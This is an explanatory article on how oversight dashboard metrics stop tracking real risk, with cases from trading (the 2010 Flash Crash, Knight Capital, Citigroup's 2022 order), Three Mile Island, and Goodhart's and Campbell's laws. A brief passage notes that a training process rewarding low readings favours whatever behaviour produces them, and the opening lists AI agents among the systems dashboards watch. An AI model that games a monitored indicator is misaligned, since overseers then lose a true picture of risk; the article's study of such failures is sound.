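# When an oversight dashboard's metric stops tracking risk: proxy failure in trading and other delegated systems

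## What does an oversight dashboard measure, and what does it stand in for?

An oversight dashboard is a screen of numbers and alerts that a person uses to watch work done by someone or something else. Trading firms use dashboards to watch automated strategies, companies use them to watch contractors, and developers use them to watch AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The overseer is the person or team that watches and can intervene. A delegated system is the machine, person or organisation that does the work on behalf of someone who cannot check every action. The dashboard shows the overseer a set of indicators, which are numbers or signals such as a count of open trades or a total of alerts.

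Overseers usually watch an indicator because of the underlying risk it is meant to represent, which is the likelihood and size of some harm. An indicator that stands in for something harder to measure is a proxy. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines "indicator" in the technical sense as a proxy for things that nobody can measure directly, but adds that people often use the word more loosely for any data about social conditions. The difference matters because an accurate count can still be a bad proxy. Many writers call every such failure an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, but strictly the law covers only some of them.

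### A small trading account

Suppose a firm lets a computer program buy and sell shares through an account without human approval. A risk manager sits at a screen and can switch the program off. The program is the delegated system, the risk manager is the overseer, and the harm the firm worries about is a sudden large loss, say more than $100,000 in one day.

The screen shows the program's positions. A position is a holding whose value changes with a market price. The program can buy shares, which gives it a long position that gains when the price rises. It can also sell short: it borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, and so gains when the price falls. Say that it owns 20,000 shares of one company at $60 each and has sold short 20,000 shares of another at $50 each. The notional value of a position is the full market value of the assets to which it refers, so here the two notional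 values are $1.2 million and $1 million. (The term is most useful for contracts on which a trader puts down only a small deposit. Notional value counts the whole of the assets behind the contract, however small the deposit.)

Suppose an account holds $1.2 million of one share and is short $1 million of another. Its gross exposure is the sum of the two positions, $2.2 million, and its net exposure is the long position minus the short, $200,000. Both figures are correct, though one is eleven times the other. If both share prices fall by 10%, the account loses $120,000 on the long position and gains $100,000 on the short, for a net loss of $20,000, or 10% of net exposure. If the first price falls by 10% and the second rises by 10%, the account loses $220,000, or 10% of gross exposure. Which figure better reflects the risk depends on how the two prices move together, which neither figure measures.

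The firm can also set limits on what it measures. A hard limit blocks an action, so the order system rejects any order that would take gross exposure above $5 million. A soft limit triggers a warning that the user can override. For example, a box appears at $4 million, and the risk manager can dismiss it.

### Why overseers settle for proxies

This screen doesn't show the chance of losing $100,000 tomorrow. The risk manager could try to estimate that chance by counting losses, but such losses are too rare for them to learn much quickly. If one comes on average every 500 trading days, and the days are independent, the chance that a month of about 21 trading days passes without a large loss is about 96%. If someone then changes the program and the risk triples, the chance is still about 88%. The risk manager can therefore learn almost nothing from a quiet month about which program is running.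 They can learn more from a month with a large loss, but by then the firm has already lost $100,000. Gross exposure, by contrast, is available after every order at almost no cost.

Other harms are common enough but appear late or are hard to observe. Manheim discusses both problems in *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023). The outcomes people want from education, such as a satisfying life or an informed citizenry, appear long after anyone has to judge a school, so schools and colleges rely on grades and completion rates, which are only weakly connected to those outcomes. In nutrition research, asking people what they ate is much easier than measuring it, but their answers are inaccurate.

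Proxies can still be reasonable, but convenience strongly influences which one a dashboard shows. Manheim's example is the h-index, a score that the physicist Jorge Hirsch based on how often other researchers cite a scientist's papers. Hirsch recommended it partly because anyone could easily compute it from an existing database, and Manheim argues that the availability of the data largely determined the choice. A position count is similarly convenient for a trading firm because the order system already holds it.

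### Tracking, and what an average can hide

An overseer needs a proxy to track the underlying risk. A proxy tracks risk to the degree that the overseer can use it to estimate or rank that risk in the conditions where decisions are made. A risk manager who has time to inspect one of ten accounts needs only a correct ranking, but someone deciding how much money to hold in reserve also needs to know the size of the risk.

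A metric can correlate perfectly with risk and still misstate it. A faulty screen that always displayed half the true exposure would rank the accounts correctly but understate the exposure of every one. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) separated constant error (bias) from variable error (unreliability), and warned that people tend to overlook bias when they define a measure's validity as its correlation with some criterion.

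The phrase "in the conditions where decisions are made" matters just as much. Take the trading account over a year of 250 trading days, and suppose that somebody could work out afterwards what a bad hour would have cost on each of them. Keep the likelihood of a bad hour the same throughout, so that only its cost varies. The figures are invented:

| Days | Market | Gross exposure on the screen | Cost of a bad hour |
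| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49 | ordinary | $1 million | $10,000 |
| 49 | ordinary | $2 million | $20,000 |
| 49 | ordinary | $3 million | $30,000 |
| 49 | ordinary | $4 million | $40,000 |
| 49 | ordinary | $5 million | $50,000 |
| 5 | stressed | $1 million | $60,000 |

Over the whole year, exposure and cost are strongly correlated, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Yet the screen shows its lowest reading on the five days when a bad hour would cost the firm most. The soft limit of $4 million produces warnings on 98 days, but on none of those five. A risk manager who had seen only the 245 ordinary days would have found a correlation of exactly 1 and had good reason to trust the exposure reading.

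This pattern is plausible. A program may well cut its holdings when markets become volatile, while the same volatility makes each remaining dollar riskier. A more general version of the problem occurs at the top of any scale. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Manheim notes that among the very tallest people, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. An overseer who looks only at the highest readings is therefore using the indicator where it discriminates least well. To find out whether an indicator tracks risk under stress, the overseer has to examine the stressed days separately, but there are only five of them.

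### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

So far, nobody in the example has tried to influence the number. The best-known statements about failing proxies are about what happens when people try to influence a measure or start to use it to guide decisions.

Goodhart's statement came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many began to guide policy by a monetary aggregate, a total of the money in the economy that can be counted in several ways. *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own account, explains that each country tended to pick the aggregate whose past relationship with nominal incomes (incomes at current prices), and hence with inflation, looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Problems of monetary management* (1975), Goodhart concluded that any statistical pattern found in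 past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Goodhart's claim is about control and the relationship between two quantities, and it does not require anyone to cheat. The evidence behind it was thin. Goodhart himself says the line was a "humorous, throwaway" one that rested on limited observation, and the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relationships in any case. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for whichever aggregate the authorities had chosen as their target. That is suggestive, though selection could explain part of it. A central bank that picks the best-looking of several relationships has probably picked one that looked good partly by luck, and that relationship would tend to weaken even if nobody put pressure on it. However, luck alone would only bring the chosen aggregate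 back into line with the others, and would not leave it worse than them.

Goodhart also argues that when authorities change how they control something, the people they control have a reason to change their behaviour too. This is the core of the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that relationships found in past data may not survive a change of policy. Goodhart adds that authorities that have announced a target want to be seen to hit it, and may tolerate manipulation that helps them do so. A risk manager who reports to a board is in much the same position.

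Campbell's law is broader because it covers both the indicator and the work it measures. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The same paper illustrates both effects with an example from policing. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could inflate the rate by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after they had solved the case. Plea bargaining also distorted justice, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, apparently including some that the burglar had not committed.

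Campbell acknowledged that this evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", but one anecdote bears directly on his law's claim that the more a measure is used to make decisions, the more prone it is to corruption. In Chicago, officials guarded voting with elaborate precautions and the census with few, yet people trusted the census figures more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided very little.

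The most quoted wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the spread of audit in British universities, and adapts the sentence "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" from Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996). Strathern's version is the easiest to remember and also the strongest, since it drops Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more". Read literally, it is probably too strong. Campbell noted that the American cost-of-living index already fed regularly into political decisions yet seemed relatively immune to distortion, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

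### Three causes of failure

Many proxies fail even when nobody has made them a target. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018), an earlier version of the 2023 paper, lists a poor fit between the measure and the goal, cheating, and changes that make a once-useful measure irrelevant. These are three separate causes of failure if "cheating" is broadened to include any action someone takes based on the indicator.

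The indicator may have measured the risk poorly from the start. If the risk manager's screen shows only the number of open positions, a $10,000 holding and a $2 million holding each count as one. That number never tracked the size of a possible loss, so its failure can't be blamed on anyone's later behavior.

A metric can also stop tracking risk because conditions change. In the table above, gross exposure tracks risk very well until the market comes under stress and very badly after that, even though neither the program nor the risk manager responded to the reading. The oil shock is another example, to the extent that it would have upset the link between money and incomes under any policy.

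An indicator can also stop tracking risk because someone acts to change its reading. Usually they do so under target pressure, meaning a reward, limit, ranking or training process that favours particular values of the indicator. Suppose a firm pays the developers of its trading program a bonus for low gross exposure at five o'clock. They can have the program sell at five to five and buy everything back ten minutes later. The reading falls, but the risk during the rest of the day stays the same. Campbell reports a similar real case from Texarkana, where contractors taught underachieving children and were paid according to gains in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. Campbell comments that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching, but that they lose this value once the scores become the goal.

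A metric can stop tracking what it stands for without anyone being dishonest. Manheim (2018) points out that pupils at the front of a classroom typically get better grades. If the teacher responds by moving the weakest pupils to the front, the relationship will probably disappear because the teacher has acted on the indicator, even though no pupil has gamed it. Similarly, a training process that rewards low readings will favour whatever behaviour produces them, whether or not anyone intended it. A capital rule tied to value-at-risk (the modelled loss that an account should exceed on only a small, stated share of days) also creates pressure to keep that figure low.

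Goodhart's law, which theorists have since divided into several formal variants, strictly covers only failures caused by acting on the indicator. A rough test is whether the number would have misled the overseer even if nobody had attached consequences to it or used it to steer. If so, the fault lies in the measure or in changed conditions, and checking whether the measure ever worked will usually show which. Real cases often combine these causes. In the 1970s, monetary targets were affected by an oil shock and by their use for control within a few years of each other, so Goodhart had to compare the targeted aggregates with untargeted ones to draw any conclusion.

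The display can make any of these problems worse. If it labels the account's $200,000 net figure "exposure", the figure is correct, but a risk manager who takes it for the gross total will think the account is one-eleventh of its actual size. If the display doesn't show the state of the market, the five stressed days look the same as quiet ones. And if it refreshes only on the hour, the developers with the five o'clock bonus can time their sales to the refresh.

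## When do trading volume and position counts misstate risk?

The number of open positions and the trading volume in a market are easy to collect and display, but both can mislead an overseer even when nobody tries to influence them. The position count is the simpler case because a short formula gives the size of its error.

### Twenty positions, very different risks

Suppose the trading program holds n long positions of equal size, with a total value of V. Each share has the same volatility, σ, which is the standard deviation of its daily percentage change (roughly, how far a typical day's change lies from the average). The correlation between any two prices is ρ, which is 0 if they move independently and 1 if they move in lockstep.

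Each position is worth V/n, so by itself it has a daily standard deviation of σV/n dollars. To combine the positions, square that figure to get a variance and add up the n variances. Then add ρ times the same variance for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of positions, because holdings that rise and fall together reinforce each other. The square root of the total is the account's daily standard deviation:

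V × σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If $1 million is split equally among 20 positions, each with a daily volatility of 2%, the portfolio's daily standard deviation is about $7,600 when the correlation between positions is 0.1 and about $19,000 when it is 0.9. The dashboard shows 20 positions in both cases, but at the higher correlation they spread risk only about as well as 1.1 independent positions would. Correlations and volatility often rise together when a market falls. If volatility doubled to 4% and the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the standard deviation would increase about fivefold, to about $38,000, with no change in the position count.

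Now suppose the risk manager decides that 20 positions are too many and caps the count at 10. The program then puts the same $1 million into ten positions of $100,000 each. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about $8,700, so the cap has increased the risk by 14%. The cap would reduce the risk only if the program invested less than about $874,000 in the ten positions and left the rest uninvested. At a correlation of 0.9, the cap makes almost no difference, because diversification does little to reduce risk when positions move together.

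The table gives the daily standard deviation for these accounts and a few others, always with a volatility of 2%.

| Account | Positions on the screen | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million in equal long positions | 20 | $7,600 | $19,000 |
| $1 million in equal long positions | 10 | $8,700 | $19,100 |
| $1 million in long positions, $810,000 of it in one share | 20 | $16,600 | $19,700 |
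| $500,000 long and $500,000 short, ten equal positions each | 20 | $4,200 | $1,400 |
| $5 million in equal long positions | 20 | $38,000 | $95,000 |

In the account that is half long and half short, gains and losses mostly cancel while prices move together. The risk manager should therefore worry about a fall in correlation, rather than a rise as usual, because a fall would triple the standard deviation.

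The last row shows the effect of leverage, which means holding more than one's own money could buy. An account with $1 million can hold $5 million of shares by borrowing the rest, which multiplies every figure in the first row by five. If daily results followed a bell curve centred on zero, this account would lose more than $100,000 on about one day in 230 at the lower correlation and one day in seven at the higher. Real markets produce more extreme days than a bell curve implies, so the one-in-230 estimate is probably too low.

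Exposure from options can change without a trade. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and whoever sold the option must buy at that price if the owner uses the right. Suppose the program has sold puts on 20,000 shares at a fixed price of $50. While the share trades at $60, the owner will probably never use the right, and the program gains or loses about as much as if it held 2,000 shares. If the price falls to $50, the same options behave like about 10,000 shares, and at $40 like about 18,000. (Traders call the ratio of these share counts to the full 20,000 the option's delta, here 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. These values are rounded but plausible for an option with a few months to run.) As the price falls, the program's effective exposure rises from $120,000 to $500,000 and then to $720,000. The screen still shows one position, and a hard limit can't block the increase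 because the program has sent no order.

In all these cases the position count was a poor measure from the start. The program did what its developers intended, unlike the faulty software that built up unwanted positions at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The cap is slightly different, since a limit is a form of target pressure. But the main fault is still in the measure, because the count would not have shown the difference between $7,600 and $19,000 with or without a cap.

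### Volume and liquidity

Trading volume, the number of shares or contracts that change hands in a given period, is arguably more useful. Traders often treat it as a proxy for liquidity, the ease of buying or selling a given amount quickly without moving the price much. This is reasonable on most days, because a busy market usually has many people willing to trade.

On an electronic exchange, the liquidity available at any moment is largely visible in the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The quantity offered at those prices is the book's depth. Someone who wants to sell at once takes the highest standing offer to buy, then the next highest, and so on until the order is complete. A large order in a shallow book therefore moves the price a long way.

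The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, shows how much depth matters. In May 2010 each contract was worth about $50,000, and its price moved in steps of a quarter of an index point. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini trade over four days that month in *The Flash Crash* and put the average depth at the best price at roughly 500 contracts. With buyers for 500 contracts at every step, someone could sell 100 without moving the price. With buyers for only five at each step, the same sale would go through 20 steps and lower the price by nearly half a percent.

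Depth measures what people are offering to trade now, while volume measures what they have just traded. Volume can rise because many new buyers have arrived, because frightened holders are all selling, or because a few firms are passing the same contracts back and forth. All of these trades can be genuine, whereas some cryptocurrency exchanges have reported inflated volumes.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

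The best-known case of volume failing as a proxy for liquidity is the Flash Crash, in which American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, jointly wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The main share and futures indices were already down more than 4% from the previous day's close when they fell another 5–6% within minutes.

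According to regulators' figures in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the trade publication FOW, standing orders to buy E-minis fell from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held. The order was about one and a half times the size of all the standing buy orders in that market.

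The company left the sale to an algorithm. According to the official account, quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, the algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". A target like this normally keeps the seller to a small share of the market by slowing sales when trading is quiet and speeding them up when it is busy. But it works as a safeguard only if high volume means that the market can absorb more selling.

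On the three previous days, about 2.4 million E-minis traded in each 405-minute session. At that average pace, the algorithm would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in about two hours and 20 minutes. Instead, it sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. It sold faster partly because trading was already heavy before the sale began, but volume then rose much further. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that volume per minute during the 36 minutes of crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

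The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought the falling futures and sold shares against them, which spread the fall to the share market. The high-frequency traders soon began to sell what they had bought, largely to one another, in what the official report called "hot potato" trading. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

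Total volume in those 14 seconds must therefore have been about 55,000 contracts. Under the algorithm's rule, that volume alone would have justified selling nearly 5,000 contracts over the next minute. But by 2:45:28, the entire E-mini book had fewer than 1,050 contracts in standing buy orders, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

At that moment the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price had fallen 5.1% since 2:32, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%. Many individual shares had their worst price swings after the pause. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 levels.

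A volume target can feed on itself. Suppose the algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, each contract it sells changes hands m times in total, ending with someone who means to keep it, and the rest of the market trades B contracts a minute. Volume in any minute is then B plus 0.09 × m × the previous minute's volume. If m is 1, volume settles about 10% above B. If m is 6, it settles at more than twice B, and the algorithm sells about twice as fast as when m is 1, even though buyers' underlying interest is the same. Once m exceeds about 11, volume and selling grow every minute until something else stops them. These values of m are illustrative, not measured, but they show that a seller who follows volume and buyers who quickly resell are enough to create the loop.

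### Did volume mislead the algorithm?

The regulators concluded that "high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity". Three days after their report came out, the finance professor Jayanth Varma criticized it in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010). He called the claim that higher volume had made the algorithm sell faster "pure speculation", and wanted the regulators to demonstrate the effect with a simulation or some other sound method. He also asked why the trouble started when, on his reading of the report, the algorithm had sold only 3,300 contracts, worth $180 million. He thought equally fast sales of a few thousand contracts must have happened before without doing such damage.

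Later research partly answers the second objection. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by how much they traded and held, and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. In the three days before the crash, these accounts did about 34% of all E-mini trading. But their combined net holdings never exceeded roughly 4,000 contracts on those days or the day of the crash, so a sale of 3,300 could have used up most of their capacity. Slower market makers never held more than 1,500 between them.

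The same study found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' buying and selling and the price did not change significantly as the price fell, and that their share of total volume was lower on 6 May, at about 29%. These firms seem never to have been willing to hold much. On an ordinary day this hardly matters, because other buyers and sellers arrive in roughly equal numbers and someone soon buys each contract from them. On 6 May there were far more sellers than buyers. Because the volume figure consisted largely of rapid resale, it had always overstated how much the market could absorb, but only a very large seller was likely to discover this.

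*The Flash Crash*, a draft paper by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), examines the order book millisecond by millisecond as well as completed trades. It finds the data consistent with the official explanation, a large and badly executed sale in an unsettled market. It also compares the day of the crash with 9 August 2011, another stressed day. Trading volume built up similarly on both days until the crash, and the price followed a similar path over the hour around it, except for the sudden collapse and rebound. Someone watching only the volume would have had little reason to treat the two days differently.

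They also built the kind of simulation that Varma had asked for. In it, two high-frequency traders follow short price trends and trade with a third trader, who represents everyone else in the market. They counted a 5% price change within about a minute as a crash. When the third trader made 80% of the moves, none of 100 simulated markets crashed. When it made 50%, 53 crashed. Raising the share of sell orders among the third trader's orders from 50% to 54% increased the number of crashes to 68. So extra selling can make a crash more likely in a market dominated by fast traders. However, the share of sell orders is fixed in each run and doesn't grow with volume, so the simulation doesn't test the feedback that Varma doubted.

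There are also rival explanations. The market-data firm Nanex argued that the large seller never submitted orders for immediate execution, which would have made its effect on the price less direct. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that about half of the sell orders were for immediate execution. Aldrich and colleagues also found a fault in the data traders were receiving. From 2:42:45, just as the steep fall began, the public price feed was late in showing some off-exchange trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. The delay grew to 90 seconds, and for three and a half minutes nothing showed that these prices were old. Traders who saw the price jump back and forth may have sensibly withdrawn their offers. But the rush of trading may have caused the delay, and Aldrich and colleagues leave the question open.

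In 2015 the American authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, had also contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price without intending to carry them out. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year, but his plea does not establish what effect the orders had on the market on 6 May. They were typically orders to sell 2,400 contracts, placed several steps away from the current price. Using 34 days of data, Aldrich and colleagues estimated that adding orders of this size moved the price by at most 0.00014% over the next five seconds, compared with a fall of about 5% in the crash.

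That is strong evidence against Sarao as the main cause, but nearly all of the 34 days were free of crashes, and an average over them could miss an effect that appears only under extreme stress. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that trading programs reacted to orders so deep in the book. The case also shows that depth can mislead an overseer who uses it in place of volume, because traders can add to the displayed depth with orders they hope will never be filled. Depth would then fail because traders deliberately manipulated it, whereas volume soared on 6 May without any need for deception.

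Much of the official claim about volume is still supported. The records show that volume soared while depth collapsed. The algorithm's instruction also implies that it sold faster as volume rose, if it kept to its target. It remains uncertain how much this acceleration deepened the crash, because none of these studies compares the sale with the same sale at a steady pace.

Volume probably failed as a proxy mainly because conditions had changed. Standing buy orders had already fallen by more than half before the sale began, on a day of unusually heavy trading, so volume would have overstated liquidity even for someone who was only watching. The algorithm also sold faster as volume rose, so its own sales may have helped to speed it up. If that feedback was strong, part of the failure falls under Goodhart's law in the strict sense, although nobody at the fund company wanted to inflate volume.

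## How can a screen make a large risk look ordinary?

The volume figure that misled people on 6 May 2010 counted real trades. A display adds another possible failure, because the overseer may misunderstand the figure the system holds. Investigators have documented this in detail for a nuclear accident in 1979, a software failure at a trading firm in 2012 and a mistyped order at a bank in 2022. All three were failures of display and control. None is strictly an example of Goodhart's law, because nobody was trying to make a number look good.

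### Three Mile Island: a light wired to the command

At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The steam generators remove heat from the water that cools the reactor, so this water grew hotter and expanded. Its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let some of it escape. Within seconds the reactor also stopped its nuclear reaction, but radioactive decay still produced about 6% as much heat as before, and the core could overheat if the water no longer covered it.

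The valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for two hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators relied on the light and did not heed other signs of a leak.

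The display was at fault because its light showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's actual position. The light looked the same whether the valve closed or stuck open. Suppose that valves of this kind stick once in every 50 openings (an invented figure). The chance of a stuck valve is then 2% both before and after the operator looks at the light. If a sensor on the valve itself had been right 99% of the time, a reading of "closed" would have cut that chance to about 0.02%, and a reading of "open" would have raised it to about 67%.

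The valve had stuck open in an incident the year before, so the plant installed the light. The light presumably gave the operators more confidence than they would have had without it.

The water level in the pressurizer also misled the operators. The pressurizer is a tank connected to the cooling system, with steam at the top and water below. Operators used its water level to judge how much water the whole system held, which works in normal running. But now water was escaping through a valve on top of the tank, and steam bubbles forming in the reactor pushed more water up into the tank, so its level rose while the total amount of water fell.

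Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically started adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Two and a half minutes later, an operator shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute, because the rising water level suggested that the system was about to fill completely, which his training had taught him to prevent. More than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes, and by 6:48 a.m. as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water.

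The light was a poor measure from the day the plant installed it. The level reading was correct and had been a good proxy until conditions changed. After that it was misleading, because it rose as the danger grew.

The operators had other evidence, but it was ambiguous or hard to pick out. The recorded temperature of the pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a slight leak had kept that pipe near 200°F for some time, so the crew attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief opening. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later testified that he had wanted to throw away the alarm panel. A yellow maintenance tag covered a light that would have shown a different valve was closed, though this had little effect on the outcome.

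The display was only part of the cause of the accident. The pressure in the system was falling while the level rose. This combination should have alerted the crew to a leak, but they had never met it in operation or on a simulator, and the commission judged their training deficient. If they had left the emergency pumps running, the accident would have stayed minor even with the open valve and the misleading light.

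### Knight Capital: positions without limits

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange started a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight Capital had written software to take part in it. The software ran in an order router, a program that splits a customer's order into pieces and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what went wrong. Knight agreed to this order, which settled the SEC's case, without admitting or denying the findings.

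The router ran on eight servers. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of them, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once activated it. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that counted how many shares of an order had been traded, without retesting Power Peg. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending out pieces of each order, with no count to stop it when the order was complete.

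In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. Its gross exposure (the sum) was about $6.65 billion, and its net exposure (the difference) was about $0.35 billion. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, about 7% of its gross exposure and more than its entire net exposure.

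Net exposure was a poor guide to Knight's risk because its own orders were moving prices. In 75 of the stocks, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. Its buying presumably drove up the prices of the stocks it was accumulating, and its selling drove down the others, so it stood to lose on both its long and short positions once prices returned to normal. However, Knight set at least one of its limits on gross positions, so the small net figure may not have misled anyone that morning.

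Knight's main tool for watching risk, PMON, displayed positions after the trades had taken place. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account. This account temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that the firm's systems could not match to the unfilled part of an order, and Knight had given it a gross limit of $2 million. If all the unwanted trades landed there, the account's positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute over those 45 minutes, and at that pace they passed the limit in under a second.

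PMON did not display the account's limit, so anyone watching had to know it already to recognise that the account had exceeded it. The tool raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, which meant someone had to be looking at it to notice a problem. It also lagged when trading was heavy, making its reports inaccurate on the morning they mattered most. At the average pace, each minute of delay would have hidden another $150 million. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the positions had come from.

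Knight staff had received an earlier warning by email. From about 8:01 a.m., some orders for trading before the market opened triggered automatic emails that mentioned the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, when normal trading began, a group of staff had received 97 of them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The SEC says that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the event. That is probably right, although it is much easier to tell afterwards which automatic emails mattered.

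The display arguably did less harm at Knight than at Three Mile Island, because senior staff saw the positions growing from the start. But they had no quick way to stop the trading. Knight had not tied the $2 million limit to any automatic control, PMON could not block orders, and staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. A screen that showed the $500 million balance next to the $2 million limit might still have saved some minutes, because the balance would have been hard to mistake for a routine matching problem.

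### Citigroup: a missing price and an expected number

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool for working out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order system. The system had one field for the sale's notional value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended sale.

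The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, gives the fullest account of the firm's controls in its *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms behave in markets, investigated separately, and its *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through Citigroup's systems step by step. The firm settled with both regulators.

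The trader checked a single field to confirm the size of the basket. The field was supposed to show the number of units multiplied by the index's previous closing price, but the outside feed that supplied the price was down, so the system used −1 instead. The 58 million units therefore appeared as −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a law firm's commentary on the case, says a minus sign is presumably easy to overlook. Even someone who noticed it may not have found it odd on an order to sell.

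This fault is a default value that looks plausible. With a multiplier of −1, the field could only repeat the number the trader had typed into the units box, so it could not reveal that the number was in the wrong box. A correct order might have looked wrong, because a sale of $58 million comes to about 7,500 units and the field would presumably have shown −7,500. A blank field would have been much harder to read as confirmation. Several other fields on the same screen showed the basket's true value, but the trader did not check them.

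### 711 warnings, 18 at a time

At 08:56 a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible. Reading them all at one a second would have taken almost 12 minutes. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings were for hard limits and the rest for soft ones. The trader could override every soft warning with one click, without scrolling down, and did so. Orders were reaching the trading algorithm by 08:56:40.

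Citigroup had a soft limit for this kind of mistake, which gave a warning whenever a whole basket was worth more than $100 million. This basket was worth 4,440 times that amount. The limit triggered, but the system could not calculate the total without market data. The warning, at the bottom of the list, read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" was the firm's term for the value of the whole basket). The value field and the soft limit both depended on market data that was missing that morning, so they were not the separate checks they appeared to be.

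The hard limits worked as Citigroup had designed them, but they applied to each stock order separately. One of them blocked any order above $2 billion. A basket of 349 orders, each just under that limit, could be worth nearly $700 billion. The hard limits stopped 58 orders and let through 291, worth about $670 million each on average. Citigroup's New York desk had a $4 billion hard limit on the whole basket, but the London desk had no such limit.

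The FCA found that a second pop-up followed the first, headed "Final Trade Confirmation". It was short and showed the number of orders and their correct total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", which makes it harder to blame the display alone. We can't tell from this whether the trader read the number, but they had already seen an apparently correct value and dismissed one warning box, so another may have seemed a formality.

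This is how the basket shrank on its way to the market, on the FCA's figures:

| Stage | Stock orders | Notional value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted by the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
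| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

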